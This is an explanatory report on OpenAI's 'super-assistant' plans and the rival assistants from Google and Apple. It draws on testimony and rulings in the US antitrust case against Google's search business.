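# Plans for a single AI assistant that mediates access to the internet

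## How people reach websites and services today

OpenAI, Google and several other technology companies plan to build AI assistants that would handle most of what a person does online, from searching and shopping to sending messages. A user would go through one assistant to reach nearly every website and service they use. No single product has that role now. People go online through a series of products from different companies, often without noticing them, and an assistant would take over the work of some or all of these products.

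### The chain from a person to a website

Suppose somebody wants to buy running shoes on a phone. The phone runs an operating system, the software that controls the hardware and that every other program depends on. The person opens a browser, a program that displays web pages, and types "running shoes" into the bar at the top. The browser sends those words to a search engine, which returns a page of links and advertisements, and the person taps a link to open a shop's website. The person can also install the shop's own app from an app store and from then on reach the shop without a browser or a search engine.

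| Link in the chain | What it does | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Device | Gives the person a screen, a keyboard and a microphone | Apple (iPhone); Samsung, Motorola and others (Android phones) |
| Operating system | Runs the device and every program on it | Apple (iOS), Google (Android), Microsoft (Windows) |
| Browser | Displays web pages | Apple (Safari), Google (Chrome), Microsoft (Edge), Mozilla (Firefox) |
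| Search engine | Finds pages that match a query | Google, Microsoft (Bing) and smaller rivals |
| App store | Supplies programs for the device | Apple (App Store), Google (Play Store) |
| Website or app | Sells, informs or provides a service | The shop, newspaper, bank or other business |

Apple and Google each control several links. An iPhone comes with Apple's hardware, operating system, browser and app store. Google makes Android and its main app store, and it used them to secure the browser and search links as well. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026), filed in the government's antitrust case over Google's search business, Google licensed the Play Store and its other Android apps to phone makers for free. In return, the makers had to put Google's search box on the home screen and preload Chrome,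 which sends its users' searches to Google.

An intermediary is a service through which two other parties reach each other. The search engine connects the runner with the shoe shop, much as an estate agent connects the buyer and seller of a house. A browser is less clearly an intermediary, because it opens whatever address its user types and takes no part in the sale. But the company that makes the browser also picks which search engine receives the user's searches, and that choice affects which shops the runner sees.

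An access point is a place on a device where a person can start a search or a request, such as the bar at the top of the browser. Most people reach a search engine through that bar, a search box on the home screen, a separate search app or a bookmark, and relatively few type its web address. On recent Android phones, people can also speak to an assistant by holding down the power button for a few seconds or saying "hey Google".

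A default is the service that an access point uses unless the user changes it. On a new iPhone, words typed into Safari's bar go to Google. The owner can switch to another search engine in the settings, but the trial court in the government's case found that users rarely do so. Many do not know that a default exists or that they can change it, and others may give up looking for the right menu. Defaults therefore determine where a very large share of searches go. The court also found that about half of all US queries passed through access points where Google had paid to be the default. Another fifth came through user-downloaded copies of Chrome, which also uses Google by default.

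### Search engines, language models, chatbots and agents

A general search engine answers queries on any subject by searching an index of the web. It builds the index in advance, using programs that visit web pages and copy them into a database. When a query arrives, the engine retrieves the pages that match, ranks them by how well they seem to answer it, and returns links to the best ones. A person can ask Google about flu symptoms, train times or running shoes. Expedia answers only questions about travel, and the court treated such specialized sites as complements to a general search engine because people use the two for different purposes. Most queries earn the search engine nothing, and its money comes from those that suggest a wish to buy. Advertisers bid to have their text ads appear when a query contains a particular word, such as "shoes".

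Language models work differently, by predicting text. Judge Amit Mehta's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), a later ruling in the same case from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, describes language modeling as predicting the most likely next token, which is a short word or a small unit of language. Given "Once upon a time, there was a", a model might continue with "war between two kingdoms". Asked when Abraham Lincoln was born, a model working on its own produces 1809 by the same process, without looking anything up. Developers train the model on huge amounts of text, most of it from public web pages, adjusting billions of internal numbers until its predictions reflect that text.

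A chatbot is a program for conversing with a language model. A tenant might use a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini to draft a letter to the landlord about a broken boiler. An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as clicking, buying or sending, as well as producing text. An agent asked to buy running shoes could open a shop's website, choose the right size and pay. The difference is one of degree, since a chatbot that searches the web before answering also takes a small action for its user.

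The line between search engines and chatbots is also unclear. Witnesses from both Google and OpenAI told the court that the two overlap. People ask factual questions of both, but they also use chatbots for computer code, images and homework help, which search engines did not traditionally provide. Chatbots had not taken over navigational queries, in which a person types a site's name to reach it, and in early 2025 people seldom used them for shopping queries. The products have also adopted features from each other. Many chatbots now search the web and cite the pages they find, while Google in 2024 added AI Overviews, which are summaries of search results written by a language model and shown above the links. The court treated Google's Gemini app as a search access point in its own right.

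### Why a few intermediaries end up with most of the users

An intermediary with many users tends to gain more, because each user makes the service a little better for the others, which economists call a network effect. In search, this works mainly through data. A search engine records what people type, which results they click, how long they spend on the results page and whether they come back to it after following a link. Someone who returns at once probably did not find what they wanted. Over millions of searches, these records help engineers rank pages, decide which sites to index and interpret misspelled words. Better results attract more users, who bring in more advertising revenue. The company can spend that revenue on improving the engine or buying default positions, either of which brings more queries.

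By the time of the trial, this loop had opened a very wide gap between Google and its rivals. Google handled about 80 percent of US queries in 2009 and nearly 90 percent in 2020. It received nine times as many queries each day as all its rivals combined, and nineteen times as many on mobile devices. Google used thirteen months of user data for one part of its ranking system. Microsoft's Bing, the second-largest search engine in the country with about 6 percent of queries, would have needed more than seventeen years to collect the same amount.

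Suppliers such as advertisers and app developers go where the users are. Advertisers divide their spending among search engines roughly in line with market share, so an engine with 90 percent of the queries can expect about 90 percent of the spending on text ads. App developers write first for the phones that most people own, and people in turn prefer phones that have the apps they want.

Neeva, a subscription search engine founded by a former Google executive, shows how much default placement matters to a newcomer. It had investors, built its own index, and could answer 60 percent of queries without outside help. But it was not the default search engine on any large scale and had to find users in less efficient ways. It closed within four years of launching its search engine.

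The largest firm need not stay the largest. The trial court found that even a small amount of extra data can noticeably improve a search engine that has little, which implies that a rival could become good well before it had as much query data as Google. In the same ruling, *United States v. Google LLC*, Mehta (2025) wrote that network effects and people's tendency to stay with a default are features of the search market that Google's contracts did not create. In his view, the contracts ensured that Google got most of the benefit from these features.

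Chatbots are the best evidence that a newcomer can reach users despite an entrenched firm. Google estimated in March 2025 that ChatGPT was receiving 1.2 billion queries a day, against more than 200 million for Meta AI and about 140 million for Google's own Gemini app. ChatGPT grew this large while Google was the default search engine on most American phones. But the new market was also concentrated, with ChatGPT receiving about seven in ten of the daily queries to the six chatbots in Google's estimate. Either a head start or a network effect could explain that share, and these figures alone are not enough to tell which.

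### What the law does about powerful intermediaries

Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the US antitrust statute of 1890, forbids a company to gain or keep a monopoly by means other than competition on the merits. A monopoly won with a better product is lawful, so the government must prove in court that the company used other means.

The EU's Digital Markets Act imposes duties on very large platforms without requiring such proof. It applies to companies that the European Commission has designated as gatekeepers, meaning firms that others must go through to reach their customers. The Commission writes in *Questions and Answers* that the Act is meant to keep digital markets contestable and fair. By January 2026 there were seven gatekeepers with 23 designated services, according to the law firm Roschier's *Digital Markets Act* overview.

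Since January 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has been able to give a company "strategic market status" in a particular activity and then write rules for that company alone. The status does not imply wrongdoing and brings no immediate duties, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). In October 2025 the CMA gave the status to Google for general search, and to both Apple and Google for their mobile platforms. These platforms include operating systems, app distribution and browsers, according to *CMA confirms Apple and Google have strategic market status in mobile platforms* (2025) by the technology law society SCL. That covers most of the steps between a phone's owner and a website. In June 2026 the CMA imposed three conduct requirements on Google's search business, according to its *Promoting competition and innovation in digital markets* page.

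### The 2024 ruling against Google

The US Justice Department and eleven states sued Google under Section 2 of the Sherman Act in October 2020, and most of the other states soon brought a similar suit. The trial took place in autumn 2023. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in his August 2024 *Memorandum Opinion* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2024) that Google had unlawfully maintained monopolies in the markets for general search services and for the text ads that appear with search results.

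The case concerned contracts under which Google paid browser makers, phone makers and wireless carriers a share of its advertising revenue to make it the default search engine. By 2021 these payments came to $26.3 billion a year, almost four times everything else that Google spent on search. Some of the contracts allowed partners to install a rival as well, but the Congressional Research Service explains in *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief, in Google Search Antitrust* (2025) that Mehta found them exclusive in practice. Exclusive contracts are not automatically illegal, even for a monopolist, so the plaintiffs had to show harm to competition. Mehta found that they had. The contracts closed off about half of the search market to rivals and deprived them of the data they needed to improve. They also weakened the incentive to invest in search, including for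 Apple, which received $20 billion from Google in 2022 and had a reason to stay out of the business. Finally, they allowed Google to raise the price of text ads without fear of losing advertisers.

Google argues on appeal that it "prevailed in the marketplace fair and square" and that Apple and Mozilla chose it because it gave their users the best experience and earned them the most revenue, as MediaPost reports in *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*. Mehta accepted much of this. He called Google's search engine the industry's best and did not think the contracts were the only reason for its dominance. The disagreement is mainly over how much the contracts added. Google's 80 percent share in 2009 suggests that it would have led the market without them. But if Google had expected nearly everyone to choose its search engine anyway, it would have had less reason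 to spend $26.3 billion a year on being the default. Google and the government have both appealed against parts of the outcome and have asked the appeals court to hear the appeals as soon as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

After finding Google liable, Mehta held a further hearing in April and May 2025 to decide what the company should have to do. The market had changed since the 2023 trial, when no witness testified that generative AI posed a near-term threat to search engines, and the first witness at the new hearing put the technology at the center of the case. The court needed to know whether chatbots could become rivals to Google Search and whether Google might come to dominate them too, so executives of the AI companies had to testify about what they were building. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT at OpenAI, said the company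 wanted to turn its chatbot into a "super assistant" that could help with any task a user requested. In one example discussed in his testimony, a user would ask to buy shoes, and the assistant would find the options and complete the purchase.

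## What OpenAI means by a super-assistant

The term "super-assistant" also appears in an internal OpenAI plan for the first half of 2025, titled "ChatGPT: H1 2025 Strategy". The plan is dated December 2, 2024, according to the US Department of Justice's list of the hearing's exhibits, *U.S. and Plaintiff States v. Google LLC* (2025), which the department posted on April 23, 2025, the day after Turley testified. Law360's *ChatGPT Exec Says Google Data Access Could Aid Rival AI* (2025) reports that Turley told the court he did not use the term in public and that the product was only an aspiration for now.

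### The plan of December 2024

OpenAI meant to begin turning ChatGPT into a super-assistant in the first half of 2025. In passages quoted in 9to5Mac's *Court documents reveal OpenAI is coming for your iPhone*, the company describes an assistant that "knows you, understands what you care about" and can help with whatever "a smart, trustworthy, emotionally intelligent person with a computer could do". This definition covers almost everything that people do online, such as booking a dentist's appointment, disputing a phone bill or comparing mortgages, but leaves out physical work.

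OpenAI calls the assistant an "entity with T-shaped skills", a phrase recruiters use for someone who knows a little about many subjects and a lot about one. The bar of the T is help with tedious daily tasks, such as finding a home, contacting a lawyer, joining a gym, buying gifts, keeping a calendar and sending emails. The stem is deep expertise in tasks that most people find impossible, starting with coding. Redactions hide the rest of the explanation of the stem, along with something OpenAI expected to have to watch as it reached "less engaged users".

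OpenAI explained that the assistant would be an entity because it would be personal to its user and available wherever the user went. The company listed its website, its own apps, the phone, email and "third-party surfaces like Siri", Apple's voice assistant, as places to reach it. A surface is any place where people can use a product. Someone could start planning a trip on a laptop and finish by email with the same assistant.

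OpenAI thought the time was right because it considered its newest reasoning models, such as o3, reliable enough to carry out tasks and not just discuss them. These models work through a problem in steps before answering. A tool called computer use, which lets a model operate a computer, would allow ChatGPT to do more of those tasks itself. The company described the result as "just ChatGPT" and did not want to call it a search engine, a browser or an operating system, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI sees human interaction as a competitor to ChatGPT's super assistant ambitions*.

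The plan lists two groups of competitors. In the short term they were other chatbots, including Claude, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot. In the "broader game" they were search engines, browsers and "even interactions with real people". The last item could mean only that someone who asks ChatGPT about a rash or a restaurant does not ask a doctor or a friend. It could also mean that OpenAI hoped to fill time that people would otherwise spend with each other. The published passages fit either reading. *ChatGPT future just revealed*, from Tom's Guide, reports that ChatGPT was also supposed to help people catch up with friends, which counts somewhat against the second reading.

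Redactions hide the name of one rival that OpenAI considered especially threatening. Unlike Google, this company could add AI to its existing products without damaging its business. The Decoder guesses that the rival is Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. Meta would also fit the description, since it can add an assistant to Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and has no search business to protect.

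OpenAI also planned to build two "moats", or defenses against competitors, in 2025 to increase daily use and make ChatGPT clearly better than other assistants. The expected results are public but the methods are not, so the document doesn't explain how OpenAI intended to keep its users from leaving. OpenAI would put growth first and start testing new ways of making money in the second half of 2025. At the time, it considered its independence from advertising an advantage.

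Google and OpenAI disputed in court how seriously to take these plans. Google's lawyer confronted Turley with a company document in which Turley had written that ChatGPT had "what we need to win". Turley replied that he had wanted to inspire his team in the face of major obstacles. Both sides had an interest in their reading, because Google wanted to show that OpenAI was thriving without the court's help, and OpenAI hoped to gain access to Google's search data. But OpenAI wrote its definition of a super-assistant for its own staff months before the hearing, so the definition is good evidence of what the company wanted to build, though weaker evidence of what it expected to finish on time.

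### Why the plan depends on search

OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT still needed "a search index and the ability to take actions on the web" to become its users' interface to the internet. It needed the index because a language model working alone has no information about events after its developers collected its training data, and it sometimes produces made-up information. It cannot be relied on to answer whether the gym is open today, for example. Developers reduce these problems by grounding the model, which means giving it search results or other documents to base its answer on.

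OpenAI began basing some of ChatGPT's answers on other companies' search results in 2023, according to the US Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Remedies Proposed Findings of Fact* (2025). Turley testified to "significant quality issues" with these suppliers, and Google had turned down a request for its results. According to the department's filing, the super-assistant would include search but would not copy Google Search. That description suited the government, which wanted the court to treat AI companies as possible competitors in search. But Judge Mehta reached a similar view, calling search "a necessary component of this product vision", as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *How AI Upended a Historic Antitrust Case Against Google*.

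Two OpenAI presentations among the exhibits confirm that search was a priority both before and after the strategy document. The first, from June 2024, is titled "Why are we solving 'Search'?" The second, from January 2025, sets out a product vision and strategy for search in the coming year. One of its slides, published by the US Department of Justice, compares the number of AI-assisted searches each day in December 2024. OpenAI's largest competitor in AI search was Google's AI Overviews, a feature that people received automatically when they used Google. OpenAI put it at 595 million searches a day, about 7 percent of Google's 8.3 billion daily queries, and noted that some reports were as high as 14 percent. Perplexity, a start-up that answers questions from search results, had 20 million, ten times as many as at the beginning of the year. ChatGPT's figure is redacted, but Turley testified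 that ChatGPT trailed AI Overviews by a wide margin.

Turley was cautious about OpenAI's chances of building its own index. In testimony shown in a US Department of Justice exhibit, he said that a bit more than half of what people wanted from ChatGPT depended on "long-tail" queries. These come up too rarely for a search engine to learn much from earlier users. He expected the hardest fifth of the work to be full of them, and OpenAI had not yet finished the easier four-fifths. Publishers also have good reason to let Google copy their pages, because Google sends them readers, but OpenAI sent far fewer. Turley feared that publishers would opt out before the product was good enough to change their minds, according to the US Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Remedies Closing Argument* (2025).

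When Mehta asked how long it would take OpenAI to compete with Google Search if it had Google's data, Turley suggested five years, though he said only that OpenAI would have "extreme clarity on whether or not that goal is achievable" by then. The strategy document had suggested that an index might begin to appear in the second half of 2025.

### Five tests for a super-assistant

Based on OpenAI's description, a super-assistant can be defined as an AI assistant that can help with nearly any computer task, remembers its user, acts on the user's behalf, is available on every device, and is where the user normally starts. An assistant can be tested against each part of this definition.

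A product passes the test of breadth if it can handle unrelated tasks, such as answering a tax question and choosing a birthday present. Memory means using what the assistant learned in one task to improve another. If a user mentions a nut allergy in March, the assistant should take it into account when it picks a restaurant in June. Power to act means being able to change something outside the conversation, for instance by sending an email as well as drafting it. Presence means being available on the user's phone, computer and car, including devices that other companies make. A product passes the last test, first point of entry, if its user turns to it, by habit or by default, before opening a search box, a website or another app.

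Older products pass some of these tests. The table describes them in their traditional form, without a built-in AI agent. It includes WeChat, Tencent's Chinese messaging app, because journalists often compare OpenAI's plans with it. WeChat is the best-known "super app", an app that contains many other services. Its users can also pay in shops, order a taxi and open thousands of small programs that other businesses wrote for it.

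| Test | Search engine | Browser | Operating system | WeChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth of tasks | Mostly finding information | Anything on the web | Anything on the device | Messages, payments and many services |
| Memory of the user | Past searches | History and passwords | Files and settings | Contacts and payments |
| Power to act | No | No | No | No |
| Presence on every device | Yes | Yes, on most | Only on devices built for it | Mainly on phones |
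| First point of entry | Often | Often | Yes | Often, in China |

Unlike all four, the super-assistant could act for the user. Someone who books a train through WeChat never leaves the app, but still picks the train, fills in the form and submits it. With a super-assistant, the person would only state the destination and the latest acceptable arrival time, and perhaps approve the payment. A business also has to write a program for WeChat before people can use its services there, whereas an agent that operates web pages as a person does can try to buy from a shop whose owner has never dealt with OpenAI.

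The strategy document requires a super-assistant to understand what its user cares about, so storing information about the user is not enough. A browser that fills in a saved address has a limited form of memory, but it does not use the address to advise the user against a job with a two-hour commute.

The iPhone shows why presence and first entry are separate tests for ChatGPT. Under a deal with Apple, Siri can pass some requests to ChatGPT. ChatGPT is present on the phone and may write the answer, but the person speaks to Siri first, and Apple decides which requests to pass on. In the strategy document, OpenAI complained about "powerful incumbents" that would use their control of distribution to favor their own products. It wanted people to be able to make ChatGPT the default assistant on iOS, Android and Windows. Turley called distribution "existential" in testimony that appears in a second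 set of closing slides from the US Department of Justice. He explained that people might think a rival's product was the only one available if it was the only one that came with the device.

A browser with an agent inside it is harder to classify. It can fill in forms and buy things, and it is the first program that many people open. But if it works only on web pages, it cannot help with a spreadsheet stored on the computer or answer a question in the car, so by the five tests it is an incomplete super-assistant. OpenAI had considered building a browser by the time of the hearing, and Turley said the company would want to buy Chrome if the court forced Google to sell it.

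### Three meanings of "single"

"A single assistant" can mean three things. The first is one assistant for all of a person's tasks. A teacher might use ChatGPT for her shopping, email and travel while her neighbor uses Gemini for the same things. Each has a single assistant, but two companies are competing for their business.

The second is one provider serving most users, which is a question of market share. Google Search already has this position in the United States without being a super-assistant, because it handles only one kind of task. Several companies could also offer super-assistants without any of them being dominant.

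In the third situation, one system acts for everybody. The same AI would write the tenant's complaint and the landlord's reply, or represent both the buyer and the seller of a car. A dominant provider makes this more likely, but two people who chose different assistants could also be relying on the same model. According to the US Department of Justice, Microsoft licenses some of OpenAI's models for Bing and Copilot while regarding ChatGPT as a competitor.

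OpenAI has stated the first as a goal. Its strategy document describes a wish "to help you with all of your life". In June 2026, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the company's core product and platform teams, spoke of a personal agent that could help "across everything in your life", at home and at work (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI's planned 'superapp' gets closer as one employee says 'chat is dead'*). Mehta found that generative AI companies in general had the same ambition.

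The second is less clear. *Built for broad benefit*, a plan published on June 8, 2026 by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has three main goals: to build an automated AI researcher, to accelerate the economy, and to give "everyone on Earth a personal AGI" (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. If OpenAI supplied such a product to everyone on Earth, it would be the largest provider by far. But people can have accounts with several companies, and Altman and Pachocki do not ask for exclusivity. They reject a future in which "a small number of institutions control most of the capability" and want power to be spread widely.

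There are reasons to give that statement limited weight. It is a public promise from a company that was preparing to sell shares on the stock market, and it sets no limit on OpenAI's market share. OpenAI also supported user choice in the 2024 document, as one would expect from a company that did not control a phone or an operating system. A company can become dominant without announcing that as a goal, and OpenAI's own estimate gave ChatGPT about 85 percent of the US chatbot market in December 2024.

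Neither the published passages of the strategy document nor the June 2026 plan includes a goal of building one system that acts for everybody. Altman and Pachocki describe a personal AGI that each person would use as they chose, and they want people to keep deciding what is worth doing. Calling the assistants personal does not establish that millions of them would act independently if they ran on one company's model.

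### From the plan to the products of 2026

OpenAI has released many of the parts that it described in 2024, though not always in the form it first chose.

| Product or plan | What it adds | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Memory across chats | Knowledge of the user | Released in 2025 |
| Operator | An agent that operates websites | Released in 2025 |
| Atlas | A browser with an agent | Released in 2025; OpenAI announced its withdrawal in July 2026 |
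| Device designed with Jony Ive | Presence away from phones and computers | Known from leaks in mid-2025 |
| Sora | Video generation, outside the assistant plan | Dropped in 2026 |
| Workspace agents | Shared agents for teams | Introduced in April 2026 |
| "Superapp" | ChatGPT, coding and partner apps together | Reported in June 2026; partly released in July |
| ChatGPT Work | An agent for long tasks across apps and files | Released from July 2026 |
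| Personal AGI | An assistant for everyone on Earth | Goal announced in June 2026 |

Observers disagreed about how much progress OpenAI had made by mid-2025. 9to5Mac considered the plan on track, pointing to Operator and to ChatGPT's new ability to remember earlier conversations. BGR's *Leaked Document Reveals ChatGPT's Plans To Build A 'Super-Assistant'* argued, in effect, that ChatGPT could not be a super-assistant without much wider access to people's data, especially on their phones. ChatGPT had gained some memory and some ability to act, but it still lacked access to the email, messages and calendars that a personal assistant would need.

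The hardware project could give OpenAI an access point of its own. The company acquired io, led by Jony Ive, who designed the iPhone at Apple. Leaks described a device that might sit on a desk, hang around the neck or fit in a pocket. It would listen continuously and tell speakers apart. OpenAI had not announced the device when BGR published its article, and the visible parts of the strategy document do not mention hardware.

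In June 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing mostly unnamed current and former employees, that OpenAI was about to rebuild ChatGPT as a "superapp". The employees described a new website and mobile app with coding tools, image generation and services from partners such as Canva and Booking.com, according to Goria (2026), in *OpenAI readies 'superapp' pivot ahead of planned IPO, FT reports*. The partner services resemble the mini programs in WeChat, another superapp, but the employees also said that agents would be at the center of OpenAI's product, which they are not in WeChat.

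Wheatley thought the overhaul was mainly about packaging and revenue, with no major new abilities. A month later OpenAI released ChatGPT Work, an agent that can spend hours on one project. Ars Technica's *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you and with you* (2026) recalls that the publication had found the year before that automated tasks in Atlas tended to stop after a few minutes. If ChatGPT Work performs as OpenAI describes, the change went well beyond packaging.

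ChatGPT Work grew out of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. This fits the T-shaped plan, in which deep expertise was to start with coding. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), more than five million people were using Codex every week, over a million of them for work other than software development. The company then extended the agent to spreadsheets, slides, documents and websites.

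Of the five tests, ChatGPT Work does best on power to act. On a desktop computer it can click, type and move files in the background. It can also run on a schedule, such as checking a set of websites every morning and sending a summary. Users decide what it may access and when it must ask for approval, and a second AI check reviews important actions in connected tools before they happen. The product is also broad, but OpenAI's examples come almost entirely from office work, such as reconciling accounts, preparing sales meetings and writing campaign briefs, whereas the 2024 document talked about finding a home and joining a gym. The shift reflects the importance of business customers, who already supplied about 40 percent of OpenAI's revenue and might supply half by the end of 2026, according to the Financial Times.

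The assistant gets its information about the user largely through connections to other companies' services, including Gmail, Slack, Google Drive and Microsoft Teams. It has a detailed picture of a person's working life if they connect all of these, and much less information if they connect none. The owner of each service also has some say over what the assistant can reach. The assistant has also become available in more places. ChatGPT Work began rolling out on the web and on phones in July 2026, first to the more expensive plans and to organizations, while the desktop app offered it on every plan, including the free one.

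The fifth test remains the hardest. When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Work, it also said it would start withdrawing Atlas, the product that came closest to replacing the program people open first to go online. It applied what it had learned from Atlas to a browser inside the ChatGPT desktop app and to an extension for Google's Chrome browser. The extension puts ChatGPT in a side panel, where it can do more than it could in 2024, but the user still opens Chrome first.

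The June 2026 plan does not resolve this. Altman and Pachocki give examples that recall the broad part of the T, such as dealing with a medical bill, learning a skill or caring for an aging parent. They do not mention search, browsers or defaults. A personal AGI could be extremely useful and pass the test of breadth without becoming people's interface to the internet, if they still reached most websites and shops in other ways.

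## The assistants planned by Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon

Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon are all building assistants. Unlike OpenAI, they already own products that people use every day. Someone might pick up an iPhone, search with Google, message a friend on WhatsApp, write a report in Microsoft Word and order dog food from Amazon without using anything made by OpenAI. These products give the companies places to put an assistant and information for it to work with, but a good assistant could also disrupt the ways the products earn money.

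| Company and assistant | What the company controls | What its assistant can do that ChatGPT cannot | Revenue at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google: Gemini | Search, Chrome, Android, Gmail, YouTube | Appear in Google's search box, browser and other services without another company's consent | Search advertising |
| Apple: Siri | The iPhone, the Mac and their operating systems | Search a person's messages and act inside other apps on an iPhone | Google's payments for searches |
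| Microsoft: Copilot | Windows, Office, Edge, Bing | Come built into Windows and Office | Software licenses sold per employee |
| Meta: Meta AI | Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, smart glasses | Draw on a person's activity on Meta's social networks | Advertising between posts |
| Amazon: Alexa+ | Amazon's shop, Echo speakers | Answer through an Echo speaker and order from the owner's Amazon account | Advertising in the shop's search results |

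### Google's universal assistant

Google's *Our vision for building a universal AI assistant*, a post from May 2025, describes an AI that understands its user's situation and can "plan and take action on your behalf, across any device". Google wanted to turn the Gemini app into this assistant, which would carry out everyday tasks, handle "mundane admin" and recommend things its user might like. The plan resembled OpenAI's super-assistant, but Google emphasized the physical world more. It wanted Gemini to become a "world model", one that can simulate parts of the world and use the simulation to plan. With a good world model, an assistant shown a leaking tap through a phone's camera could predict what would happen if its user loosened a particular nut.

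Many parts of Google's planned assistant came from two research prototypes. One of them, Project Astra, could interpret live video, view a shared screen and recall earlier information. Google then brought these abilities into Gemini Live, the Gemini app's mode for spoken conversation, and planned to add them to Search and smart glasses.

Google launched Project Mariner in December 2024 as an agent that worked in a web browser. By May 2025 it could carry out up to ten tasks at once, such as booking a hotel while researching a purchase. It took frequent screenshots, recognized the buttons and text in them, and clicked or typed, according to Android Authority's *Google quietly kills Project Mariner as the AI agent race shifts gears* (2026). Processing so many images takes a lot of computing power, and agents of this kind can be slow and sometimes choose the wrong option. SiliconANGLE's *With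 a flurry of new model features, Google outlines plan* (2025) reports that Google offered Mariner only to US subscribers of a plan costing $249.99 a month.

Google shut Mariner down in May 2026 and moved most of its features into Gemini Agent and the Gemini API, which lets outside developers use Google's models. By then Google had already added a similar agent, called auto browse, to Chrome. Bloomberg's *Google Chrome's AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026) describes how it can open several airline and hotel websites and compare their prices for a family trip. Subscribers to the AI Pro plan can request up to 20 tasks a day, and those on the more expensive Ultra plan up to 200. Google's help page, *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, calls the feature experimental and makes users responsible for what Gemini does.

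Google announced a much larger set of agents at its developer conference in May 2026. The main one is Gemini Spark, a personal agent that keeps working when its user's phone and laptop are off. According to Google's *100 things we announced at I/O 2026* (2026), users choose whether to turn Spark on, and it is designed to check with them before taking major actions. Google planned to let users authorize payments by setting a budget and naming permitted merchants. Spark worked with Google's own services first. Connections to other companies' services were to follow through MCP, a shared standard for linking AI models to other software, according to PhoneArena's *Every Gemini update Google announced at I/O 2026* (2026).

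The Search announcements bring the assistant to people who never open the Gemini app. Google combined its AI Overviews with AI Mode, a version of Search that lets people ask follow-up questions, and rebuilt the search box to accept files, videos and open Chrome tabs as well as text. It also announced information agents, which continuously watch the web for news on a subject and send updates, so a person looking for a flat could leave one running for weeks. Android is getting its own features, called Gemini Intelligence, which Google previewed for Android 17 a week before the conference, according to iGeeksBlog's *Everything Google announced at I/O 2026* (2026).

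Universal Cart, a shopping cart that follows a person across Google's services, shows what Google gains from owning so many of them. Someone can add a tent while searching or asking Gemini a question, and Google planned to later extend this to watching a camping video on YouTube or reading an email in Gmail. The cart then looks for price drops and flags products that do not work together. OpenAI can build a shopping cart, but it cannot put one inside YouTube. Google's advantage is smaller where people can connect accounts. ChatGPT can also read a user's Gmail with permission, so Google's advantage there comes mostly from convenience and control over the terms of the connection.

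People use Gemini much more than they did when Google announced the plan. The app had passed one billion monthly users by October 2026, up from 650 million a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). The research firm Comscore estimated that Gemini's share of US prompts to seven assistants rose from 17 to 30 percent between January and June 2026, while ChatGPT's fell from 70 to 50 percent. Comscore gave no margin of error, but a shift this large suggests that ChatGPT's early lead did not lock in its users. The strongest versions of Gemini cost money, though, and since October 9 people with free accounts have had only Flash-Lite, the least capable of the three models they could use before.

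### What Google could lose

A good assistant could reduce Google's advertising income. If an agent compares ten tents and buys one, nobody sees the page where the other nine sellers would have advertised. Google's search business brought in $63.35 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about half the revenue of its parent company, Alphabet, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

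*Google Admits Its AI Search Makes Less Money Than Regular Search* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Google's executives acknowledged in October 2026 that growth in AI search was hurting revenue. Search revenue grew 17 percent in the second quarter (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*) but only 12 percent in the third, even though the number of queries was growing at its fastest rate in five years. Lower earnings per AI query could explain the slowdown, but so could a weaker advertising market or a growing share of queries that never attracted advertisers. Two quarters are too few to separate these causes.

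Even so, search revenue was still growing, and Google was not holding its agents back to protect that revenue. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, said on October 28, 2026 that agentic features would come to Search next, and that the company would build the experience first, "followed by monetization". Holding the agents back could be worse for Google. VentureBeat (2025) argued that Google's search business depends on being where people start, and people who start with ChatGPT see none of Google's ads.

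### Apple's rebuilt Siri

Apple had the opposite problem from OpenAI, because its assistant, Siri, was on every iPhone but was weak. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced a multi-year agreement in a joint statement (Google, 2026). The next generation of Apple's models would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology" and would help run a more personal Siri. Apple said it had chosen Google's technology as the most capable foundation.

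Apple introduced the new version, Siri AI, in June 2026. It has what Apple calls personal context, so it can search messages, emails and photos to find a restaurant a friend recommended or a hotel confirmation number. It can also use what is on the screen. In an example from Apple (2026), a person receives a text about a potluck dinner, asks Siri what to bring, and has it add a recipe to the Notes app. Siri can take actions across apps, search the web and continue a conversation on another Apple device.

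A program called the System Orchestrator coordinates this work. It sends simple requests to a model on the phone and difficult ones to a larger model on a server. An index of the person's content supplies the relevant message or photo, and a set of tools lets Siri perform actions inside apps. Siri can't find anything in other companies' apps until their developers connect them to the index.

Siri came to the public with iOS 27 in September 2026, according to AppleInsider's *iOS 27 is available to download to your iPhone right now* (2026). It launched only in English, and Apple added more languages on October 26. Of the five tests for a super-assistant, Siri does best on first point of entry, since people can reach it with a button, a swipe or their voice. Its power to act looks more modest, because Apple's examples include drafting an email, sharing photos and splitting a restaurant bill,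 but not buying something from a shop's website.

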